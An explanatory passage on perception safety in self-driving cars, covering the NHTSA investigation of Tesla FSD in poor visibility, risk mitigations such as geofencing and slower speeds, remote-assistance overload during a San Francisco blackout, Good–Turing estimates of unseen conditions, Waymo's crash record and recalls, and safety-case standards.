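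On 17 October 2024, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) covering about 2.4 million cars. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. By then it had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that the software in the crashes the agency reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

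A late alert can be nearly as useless as no alert. The stopping-distance formula of Vassilev and colleagues gives about 81 metres for a car at 100 km/h on a dry road, assuming a one-second reaction time. At that speed the car covers 81 metres in 2.9 seconds, so an alert two seconds before impact comes too late for even an attentive driver to avoid a collision by braking.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency was concerned that the monitor failed both before and after the update.

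Tesla's public position is more confident. On an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability which, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. No later processing can recover detail from a saturated pixel, so the claim depends on how the cameras set their exposure. Tesla has also kept much of its evidence private. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks the agency to withhold the marked parts of its answers permanently, because competitors could use them and "nefarious actors" could smear the brand.

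Tesla argues more broadly that FSD makes driving safer overall. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, against about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Even if that comparison is fair, it averages over all conditions, so a car could crash less often overall and still have a monitor that fails in glare. An overall miss rate can similarly obscure how often a system misses the costumed children.

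In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for the monitor's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, the numbers needed for the alarm arithmetic. It also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view and then to warn the driver, and what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the braking they caused. Other questions cover why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Fewer false alarms and a quieter warning would both make the car more pleasant to use, but both could also make it easier to miss a real problem, though the letter doesn't establish that this happened.

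The letter also lists public statements for Tesla to explain, such as one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla says on its website that the driver must actively supervise FSD and that it doesn't make the car autonomous. But a driver who believes statements like the one about whiteouts may pay less attention in the conditions where that warning matters.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the changes to reduce false detections. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the analysis as ongoing in October. By 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that the agency had closed it or that Tesla had recalled cars because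 of it. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

The nine incidents don't show how often the monitor fails, because investigators started from crashes and had no count of the times it warned a driver early enough. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because Tesla said that limits in its data kept it from identifying them consistently. The case does show that a monitor can be ineffective when a driver needs it, even though the company has installed one in every car.

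### A monitor for farm machines

Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2025), from the Technical University of Munich and the electronics company Sensor-Technik Wiedemann, addressed a similar problem for farm machinery and published an error rate. Their paper, *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, describes a model that estimates from each camera image how confident one can be that the perception system will work safely. If the estimate falls below a minimum performance threshold, the monitor classifies highly automated operation as unsafe.

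In testing, the monitor classified 1,592 clear, dirty, foggy, raindrop-covered or overexposed images as safe or unsafe with 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy. This is better evidence than any publicly available for Tesla's monitor. The tested monitor's alarm also depends on how well the perception system performs rather than on how the image looks.

However, accuracy combines false alarms and missed detections, which a farmer would want to know separately. If the monitor wrongly rejected 1.1% of clear images and checked one image a second, it would interrupt the work about 40 times an hour. A tractor in an empty field can usually stop safely, so a cautious threshold is more practical there than on a motorway. The test also covered only visible damage to the image, so it doesn't show how the monitor would handle a sharp picture of something unfamiliar.

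## Reducing risk when perception may be wrong

A monitor's alarm reduces risk only if the taxi responds with a safer action. Some perception errors never set off an alarm, so developers also need measures that work without one. Keeping the taxi off a street protects a child in a dinosaur costume there, however the model would have classified the child. Driving slowly helps almost regardless of what the model perceives. A rule to brake for any solid object requires the sensors to detect the object, but the model does not have to classify it. Asking a remote assistant for help depends the most on perception, because the software must first detect that the taxi needs help.

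### Keeping the taxi away

A company can restrict its service using only a map, a calendar or a weather forecast. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. after its cars had blocked flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). Five days later, it stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. because storms were approaching, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

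Deciding when to lift a restriction is the hard part, as Waymo's experience on freeways in 2026 shows. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, which were to avoid highways until they had new software (eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Freeway driving resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and on 5 November three cars drove into the construction zone in California.

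The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by adding a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. Before it considers lifting the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The reported conditions don't include a target error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence would be enough. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't require.

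There seems to be no published rule that keeps robotaxis off the streets on Halloween or any other holiday, but San Francisco had reason to want one after the Fourth of July. Besides the cars stranded in traffic, The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes one that drove over a lit firework with passengers inside and another that caught fire after driving over fireworks, though nobody was hurt. According to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state what it could do about the traffic problems.

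California's new rules let emergency officials direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. San Francisco also uses geofences (boundaries on the cars' digital maps) to keep robotaxis out of large events, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. A company could also geofence areas where children are trick-or-treating, starting with the streets that a city such as Nashville has already closed to cars.

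A restriction costs the company fares and can move the risk elsewhere. Someone who can't get a robotaxi home from a Halloween party may drive drunk instead. Closing residential streets to the taxis from 5 to 8 p.m., while still serving the main roads, would keep most of the restriction's benefit, and passengers would only have to walk a block or two.

### Driving more slowly

The earlier stopping distances assumed a one-second reaction, but a taxi's software may need only half that. The distances here assume a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. From 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the taxi travels 5.6 metres before it brakes and 8.9 metres while braking (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), or 14.5 metres in all. From 15 mph (6.7 m/s), the total is 6.6 metres. At 15 mph, the taxi can therefore detect the child about 8 metres closer than at 25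 mph and still stop in time.

The table gives the speed at which the taxi hits a child who is standing in its path.

| Child first detected at | From 25 mph | From 20 mph | From 15 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 13 mph | Stops | Stops |
| 10 metres | 18 mph | 4 mph | Stops |
| 8 metres | 21 mph | 12 mph | Stops |
| 6 metres | 24 mph | 17 mph | 6 mph |

Even if the taxi never detects the child, at 15 mph it has only 36% of the kinetic energy it would have at 25 mph. Rain reduces braking to about 2.4 m/s², based on Vassilev and colleagues' friction value for wet asphalt, so the taxi needs nearly 13 metres to stop from 15 mph.

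A car can have little room to stop when a pedestrian comes into view. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old got out of a car near a school and crossed quickly between stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. On the assumptions above, a car needs 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.3 metres less from 15 mph. Whether that would have been enough depends on how far away she was when she came into view, which the preliminary report doesn't establish. A company that sets its own speed limits for Halloween could extend them well past the busiest streets.

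Slowing down disrupts the trip less than the other measures do. A mile takes 4 minutes at 15 mph, compared with 2.4 minutes at 25 mph. However, impatient drivers may overtake the taxi on a street full of children.

### Braking for anything solid

Factories have long protected people from industrial robots without recognising them. A typical laser scanner sweeps an area around the robot near floor level, and the robot stops if anything enters. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on where to place such safeguards, calculates the minimum distance as

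S = K × T + C

The edge of the area the scanner monitors must be at least K × T + C from the danger. K is the speed of an approaching person, usually 1.6 m/s, T is the total time needed to detect the person and stop the machine, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the scanner responds. If T is 0.5 seconds and C is 1.2 metres, the minimum distance is 2 metres. A worker in a dinosaur costume would stop the robot just as reliably as one in overalls, and a dropped box that stops it causes only a small loss of production.

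A taxi can apply the same principle to its planned path by treating any lidar cluster above the road surface there as an obstacle, even if the model can't classify it. Under this rule, the taxi doesn't brake for skeletons on lawns because they aren't in its path. A child at the kerb isn't in its path either, so the taxi still needs to recognise children to slow down before one steps out. The check can also miss obstacles. In the tests by Li and colleagues, lidar clustering missed over half of the large unusual objects.

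Needless stops are more dangerous on a street than in a factory because another vehicle may be following. Suppose a driver is one second behind the taxi at 25 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the taxi brakes at 7 m/s² for a drifting plastic bag, the driver behind will hit it at about 20 mph, even if they also brake at 7 m/s². If the taxi brakes at 3 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 7 m/s², the gap never falls below about 5 metres, but the taxi needs 26 metres to stop. It makes sense for the taxi to brake gently for a distant or doubtful object and save hard braking for one that is close and still in its path. This again requires the taxi to detect the object early or drive slowly.

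### Sensors that fail differently

Low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects radar, so a taxi with both is less likely to miss a child in glare. How much less likely depends on whether the two fail together. If the sensors miss a child in fractions p₁ and p₂ of crossings, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the camera misses 4% of children and the lidar misses 3%. If the misses are independent, 0.12% of children are missed by both. If the misses have a correlation of only 0.1, that rises to 0.45%, nearly four times as many. Weather can cause correlated misses, as when heavy rain degrades both sensors.

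It can also come from the software. Many perception systems feed camera and lidar data into one network, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each. If the camera image was nearly always sufficient in training, the network may learn to discount lidar points that don't match a familiar image. It could then ignore a dinosaur-shaped cluster of points that the lidar had measured accurately. A separate lidar check that can apply the brakes independently of the network avoids this problem, and the earlier 99.9% assumption depends on this kind of safeguard. Cars that rely only on cameras, such as Tesla's, have no second physical measurement to use for such a check.

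The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as their number. If the taxi brakes when either sensor detects a child, it misses 0.12% of children, assuming the sensors' misses are independent, but it also brakes for false detections from either one. A developer who wants fewer needless stops might require both sensors to agree. The taxi then misses 6.9% of children, more than it would with either sensor alone.

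### Asking a person

Koopman argues that remote assistance is safe only if the car can detect when it needs help, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and authority to act on the answer, and assistants rarely make dangerous mistakes.

Getting a car to request help when it needs to is a largely unsolved problem, because learned models tend to be over-confident about unfamiliar inputs. A taxi that mistakes the dinosaur for a hedge sends no request. Companies can make their cars request help more readily, but this gives the assistants more false alarms. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that its cars request help even in some situations where they could confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to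 tell him, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

A remote assistant may need more than the live picture to understand a scene. Koopman gives the example of a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back. Finding out what happened can take tens of seconds, and a taxi at 25 mph travels 11 metres every second. Waymo puts the median one-way transmission delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, but a complete answer takes seconds. The company says its requests aren't designed for real-time collision avoidance. An assistant can help a taxi that has stopped in front of a costume parade, but would respond too late if a child stepped out in front of a moving taxi.

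Operators also give their assistants different powers. Tesla told Markey that, as a last resort, its assistants can take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, lets its assistants only give advice. It says a truck that gets no reply would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional and Zoox, which develop robotaxis, also say their vehicles can stop safely without help. To stop safely, a vehicle must still find a suitable place using perception that may be unreliable, and a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard.

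The companies say their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong answer about something it couldn't determine itself. Markey's office doubts the companies' claim because an assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Markey's office also asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence, but NTSB places the assistant in Michigan, so the error isn't evidence against Waymo's centres in the Philippines.

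### When many cars ask at once

Suppose each of 1,000 taxis needs one minute of help every two hours. That makes 1,000 minutes of work every 120 minutes, enough to keep about 8 assistants busy. If the taxis make six times as many requests on an unusual evening, the company needs 50 assistants to handle the work, and a few more to avoid long waits when requests bunch together.

With only 10 assistants on duty, 10 requests are answered each minute while 50 arrive. If every taxi waits in place for an answer, about half the fleet is stationary after 20 minutes. The queue stops growing once about 800 taxis are stuck, because the remaining 200 generate only 10 requests a minute. Each taxi then alternates between 20 minutes of driving and 80 minutes of waiting.

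Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles. At the example's rates, that fleet would keep 25 assistants busy normally and 150 in the surge. Waymo's real rates are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large a surge it could handle. Zoox says it will make fewer robotaxis available if its assistants become too busy, which limits demand before the queue builds up.

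Requests to Waymo's assistants surged on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections.

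Mayor Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service about nine minutes later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the queue.

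The cars had mostly perceived the signals correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The failure came from a cautious rule that worked for one car at a time but overloaded the assistants when hundreds of cars followed it at once. The overload also supports Koopman's view that remote assistance is an essential part of the driving system, not optional advice, since the filing says the cars wait until an assistant has dealt with their request. Commentary from Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, so assistants who handle each car separately may struggle to clear a jam.

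Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The alert should shorten the delay between a surge and a suspension, which was 55 minutes in this case. Asking less often reduces the assistants' workload but removes a check, so it is safe only if the cars can judge dark intersections well enough on their own. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman calls for regulators to require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for such emergencies.

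## Estimating the risk from conditions nobody listed

Some conditions will occur on the road before anyone has thought of them, however long the list. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 calls for developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to prove by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Developers therefore have to estimate the risk from events they have never seen.

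### The heavy tail

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles and fix whatever goes wrong. How much that helps depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
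| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | Practically all, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, fixing a thousand real faults has hardly made the car any safer. To halve the rate of surprises, the developers would have to drive about 69 billion miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data page. At its stated pace of just over 4 million miles a week, driving 69 billion would take more than 300 years.

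Some real surprises are more common than others, so the first fixes probably help a lot and later ones less and less. A "heavy tail" is a huge number of kinds of surprise, each very rare, that together make up much of the risk. Koopman puts a question mark after the term in his slide on the real world because nobody has measured the tail. If the tail is heavy, *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) points out that finding enough unknown hazards before deployment may be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

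### The Good–Turing estimate

Developers can get some idea from their own logs of which column they are in. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / events seen

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the Good-Turing estimate to machine learning. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 400 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a kind not yet logged is 400/10,000, or 4%.

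This works because we can treat each logged event as if it were the next one and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. For 400 of the events it doesn't, so 4% of the events would have been new to a log of all the others. The actual next event is compared with 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so its chance of being new is also about 4%.

Koopman's two cases have the same number of failures but give very different estimates. With 100 kinds, hardly any turn up exactly once in 1,000 surprises, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 do, so the estimate is 99%. A company that publishes only its failure count therefore leaves out the more useful number, which is how many kinds turned up exactly once.

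### Why the calendar breaks both calculations

Both calculations treat events as independent draws from a mix that never changes. A fleet that tests only from February to August never drives on Halloween, however many miles it covers. Even if there were only 100 kinds of surprise, it would see the October ones zero times instead of ten. Its Good–Turing estimate of 4% would be reasonable for another day in May, but on 31 October a third of the events might be of new kinds, and nobody could predict that from the log.

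Because a festival affects a whole fleet within hours, a company can't rely on fixing faults as they appear. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that this plan assumes losses will be small between the first failure and the fix. If a fault first appears at 6 p.m. on Halloween, many other cars may encounter it before anyone reads the first report.

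Recording one Halloween doesn't cover the next, when children will dress as characters from a different film, and it can make the estimate misleadingly low. If 50 children dress as the same character, the log contains 50 sightings of that costume, so the costume doesn't count as a kind seen once.

It's better to count how many evenings each kind of costume appears on than how many times it is seen. Suppose developers list the kinds of costume they record on each of three Halloweens. If the lists have 200 entries in all and 50 kinds appear on only one list, then roughly 50/200, or 25%, of the kinds on the next Halloween's list will be new. With only one Halloween, every kind is on one list, so the formula gives 100%, which is too pessimistic.

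Even three years of Halloween recordings are a small sample. If heavy rain falls on one Halloween in ten, three years of recordings have a 27% chance of including a wet one, and developers would need 29 years for a 95% chance. They can partly make up for this by recording in many cities on the same evening, since it may be raining in one of them. Adding cities doesn't help as much with conditions that all of them share, such as costumes based on a film released nationwide that year.

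### Sampling by season and city

Developers can divide the year and the service area into cells, such as "Denver, January" or "Phoenix, Halloween evening", and set a quota of recordings for each. They then estimate the share of new kinds of conditions in each cell and weight it by how much of the service falls in that cell.

| Part of the service | Share of events | Estimated share of new kinds |
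|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Winter weather | 15% | 6% |
| Festivals | 5% | No recordings |

In this invented example, a single pooled log would give about 2.6%, with no sign that anything was missing. Estimating each cell separately gives 2.5% from the first two rows plus 0% to 5% from the festivals, so the true figure is between 2.5% and 7.5%. This range is less precise than 2.6%, but developers can use it to decide where to record next.

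Simulation can't fill the empty row. Koopman, Kane and Black note that it doesn't reduce the miles needed to observe rare events, though people in ordinary cars can drive many of those miles. A company that plans to enter a snowy city could have people drive cars fitted with its sensors there for a winter before starting service.

A local quota might catch problems like the one behind Waymo's recall after the flooding in San Antonio. The software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026). Any list of weather conditions would include floods, but a local sample might also have shown how often floodwater covers fast roads in Texas and how deep it gets.

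### What counts as a kind

The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how developers group events into kinds. If all pedestrians count as one kind, the pedestrian in the dinosaur costume isn't a new kind. If costume, light, weather and movement all define a kind, most events may be the only one of their kind. A developer could get almost any estimate between 0% and 100% from the same log, so it makes sense to fix the grouping before looking at the results.

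Pal and colleagues show the effect in data from motion sensors worn by two people. They grouped 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, and into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The share of the data in states with few examples rose each time. In another set of recordings, grouped even more finely, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples.

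They found the same 95% in records of 275 hospital admissions, and take the match as a sign that such gaps are a general property of deployed machine learning. That seems too strong, since both figures depend on how finely they divided the data. They also computed their results from observed frequencies, which assign a probability of zero to anything unseen. The 95% therefore measures how much of the data is thinly sampled, and leaves out anything that never appeared in it.

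For perception, two events are the same kind if a model that handles one will also handle the other. Human categories may not match these kinds, as with the reflective jacket and reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests.

Rare kinds of event can also cause most of the harm. Suppose familiar events cause an injury once in a million times and events of new kinds once in a thousand. If 4% of events are of new kinds, they cause about 98% of the injuries. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences, so that a fall counts for more than a walk, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind they haven't thought of. Most new kinds will be harmless, like an odd hat, but the average harm may depend almost entirely on a few that aren't, like a child hiding in a heap of leaves by the kerb.

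### Whether larger models shorten the tail

In his arithmetic, Koopman assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does not help with the others. The argument for very large models is that it can. A model trained on enormous numbers of examples of people in raincoats, wedding dresses and mascot suits may detect a person in a dinosaur costume without having seen one, because it has learned what people have in common regardless of what they wear.

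The disagreement is about how many unseen kinds of condition a model learns to handle from each one it sees. In the earlier example, testing reveals 1,000 of 100,000 kinds. If fixing each one also covers 49 similar kinds, with no overlap, half of all kinds are covered and surprises come every 2 million miles. If each fix covers 89 others, surprises come every 10 million miles. If each covers no others, surprises still come every 1.01 million miles.

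Koopman was still pessimistic in 2026. By Koopman's account, companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found, contrary to the early theory, that there are too many edge cases to capture them all with more data. Koopman accepts that a company needs to catch only enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable, but thinks this is easily a decade away, if it's possible at all.

Waymo's crash record is the best public evidence on the other side. The table below compares it with that of human drivers in the same areas at three dates. The middle row comes from a Waymo (2026) post that added Atlanta to the analysis.

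| Driverless miles | Crashes with serious injury or death | Crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 95% fewer | 82% fewer |

If growth had exposed the cars to many harmful surprises, these figures should have worsened, and they didn't. But the middle column is based on very few crashes. The published differences imply about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes in the first 170 million miles would already be roughly 92% fewer than human drivers would have had, so the improvement is consistent with Waymo having no serious crashes in the next 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 21.

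Atlanta is the newest of the five areas in the data. Over 8.6 million miles there, Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two, so this is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at IIHS, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. As the service grew between 2023 and 2024, the rate fell from 1.53 to 0.96 per million miles in Phoenix and from 2.44 to 1.41 in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, but based on only two crashes. The researchers relied on Waymo's own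 mileage figures and had to leave out other companies, which publish little or no mileage. They warn that the results may not apply to places Waymo enters later.

This is good evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver in those areas, but weaker evidence about the tail. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and in the IIHS data the other vehicle usually hit the Waymo car. We can learn little from such crashes about whether Waymo's perception can handle something new. A low crash rate is also compatible with a heavy tail, which limits how far fixes can reduce the rate, whatever the starting rate.

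The record also covers few Halloweens. Waymo drove more than 80% of its 271 million miles after the end of 2024, a period that includes only one Halloween. Waymo says its data contain no appreciable snow, though it now serves Denver.

The evidence against generalisation comes mostly from recalls. Waymo issued one in June 2026 after some robotaxis had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 19 November it filed two more, reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before the officer was briefly hidden from view.

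Any driver would list closed lanes and floods as hazards, so these failures show that a model trained on a very large fleet's data can still fail in foreseeable conditions. The case of the hidden officer is closer to Koopman's unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. Retraining doesn't always fix such faults, as with the school buses in Austin.

The recalls are consistent with the crash record because the two largely concern different roads. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas, which excludes San Antonio and the freeways. Its software seems to cope well with whatever it encounters in the places and conditions where it has driven most. The problems in 2026 occurred largely where the company had added a new kind of road or a new climate.

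Operators could provide better evidence by publishing their failures, including harmless ones, grouped by kind. If a company logged 50 failures in a year and 35 were of kinds it had seen only once, the next failure would have about a 70% chance of being a new kind. If larger models are shortening the tail of rare failures, the number of new kinds of failure per million miles should keep falling, even in the first winter in a new city.

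## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

Someone has to decide whether the service may run despite the risk that remains after all this work. They base that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A robotaxi's safety case covers many hazards, but the part about a single condition is enough to show how the argument works.

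### The argument for a costumed child

The table sets out an argument about a child in costume who crosses in front of a taxi on Halloween. Its figures come from the invented examples in earlier sections.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers identified the condition | City calendars, a list of costumes, the names of the people who compiled them | A town that holds trick-or-treating on another day |
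| They analysed the hazard | The steps from costume to missed child to collision, with a severity rating | An analysis that stops at "misclassification" |
| The requirement follows from the hazard | The calculation from one harmful failure in 100 years to a miss rate of 0.5% | A common cause that disables the safeguards |
| The training data cover the condition | Counts of costumes by light level and movement, checks of the labels | 500 witches and no dinosaurs |
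| The model meets the requirement | 600 independent crossings in unfamiliar costumes without a miss | Test costumes that also appear in the training data |
| The monitor and safeguards work | Measured detection rates, false-alarm rates and impact speeds | Results from fog used as evidence about costumes |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A decision signed by a named board or authority, for stated cities and a stated software version | A newer software version |

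The argument holds only if all seven claims do. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 70% sure of the whole argument (0.95⁷). Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, recommend managing such doubts explicitly and writing the safety case during development. Engineers can then work on the weakest claim before the design is fixed.

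For the costumed child, the weakest claim is probably that the safeguards prevent harm in 99.9% of misses. To support that figure, developers would need to see the safeguards work in about 3,000 misses. If the model misses 0.5% of 2,000 crossings a year, collecting that many would take 300 years. Developers can speed this up by suppressing the model's detections on a track and counting how often the taxi still stops. However, this test can't rule out a common cause of failure, such as a parked van that hides the child from every sensor.

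### What the standards leave to the developer

Three documents are the usual guides to writing a safety argument. UL 4600, from the American standards body UL (2023), covers driverless vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), covers AI components in road vehicles. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers machine-learning components in any industry.

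| | What the developer must argue | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Risk is acceptable despite every listed hazard, including hazards outside the ODD | The developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data, tests and field monitoring together make the AI component safe enough | The developer, from the vehicle's safety analysis |
| AMLAS | Each of six stages, from scoping to deployment, was done adequately | The developer, from the system's safety requirements |

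UL 4600 is the most useful of the three for a company that wants to exclude Halloween from the ODD rather than prepare for it. A developer who excludes a condition must still argue that the exclusion itself doesn't create unacceptable risk. In UL's example, the safety case for a vehicle that isn't designed for snow must still cover unforecast snow. The developer argues that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in that city for occasional stops to be acceptable. A company that excludes Halloween evening would similarly have to explain what happens when a taxi has a passenger on board at 5 p.m., and when a child wears the dinosaur suit in March.

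The standard does not specify what level of risk is acceptable to society or how to ensure that people who support the vehicle do their jobs well. A developer who relies on remote assistants therefore needs other evidence of how often those assistants give wrong answers.

ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on quantitative targets and threshold design, but the developer still has to choose the numbers. In Hawkins's stop-sign example for BSI, one aim of the testing is to show that the model detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The selected model met the required score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. That is good evidence of robustness, but comparing the model with people also requires measuring how well drivers do in the same haze, which the example doesn't include.

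AMLAS covers machine learning in more detail but includes less about the surrounding vehicle. Hodge and colleagues, whose account of development draws on York's methods, require independent testers to verify the model before deployment. After deployment, the system must log requirement violations that would invalidate the safety case, and developers need a strategy for responding to alerts and assessing their impact.

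A developer could permit a miss rate of 0.5% or 5% and still follow all three documents. It makes sense not to fix one number for perception, because the right limit depends on the car's speed and its other safeguards. But that doesn't explain why the company should also decide how many injured children to tolerate.

### The same argument for a train

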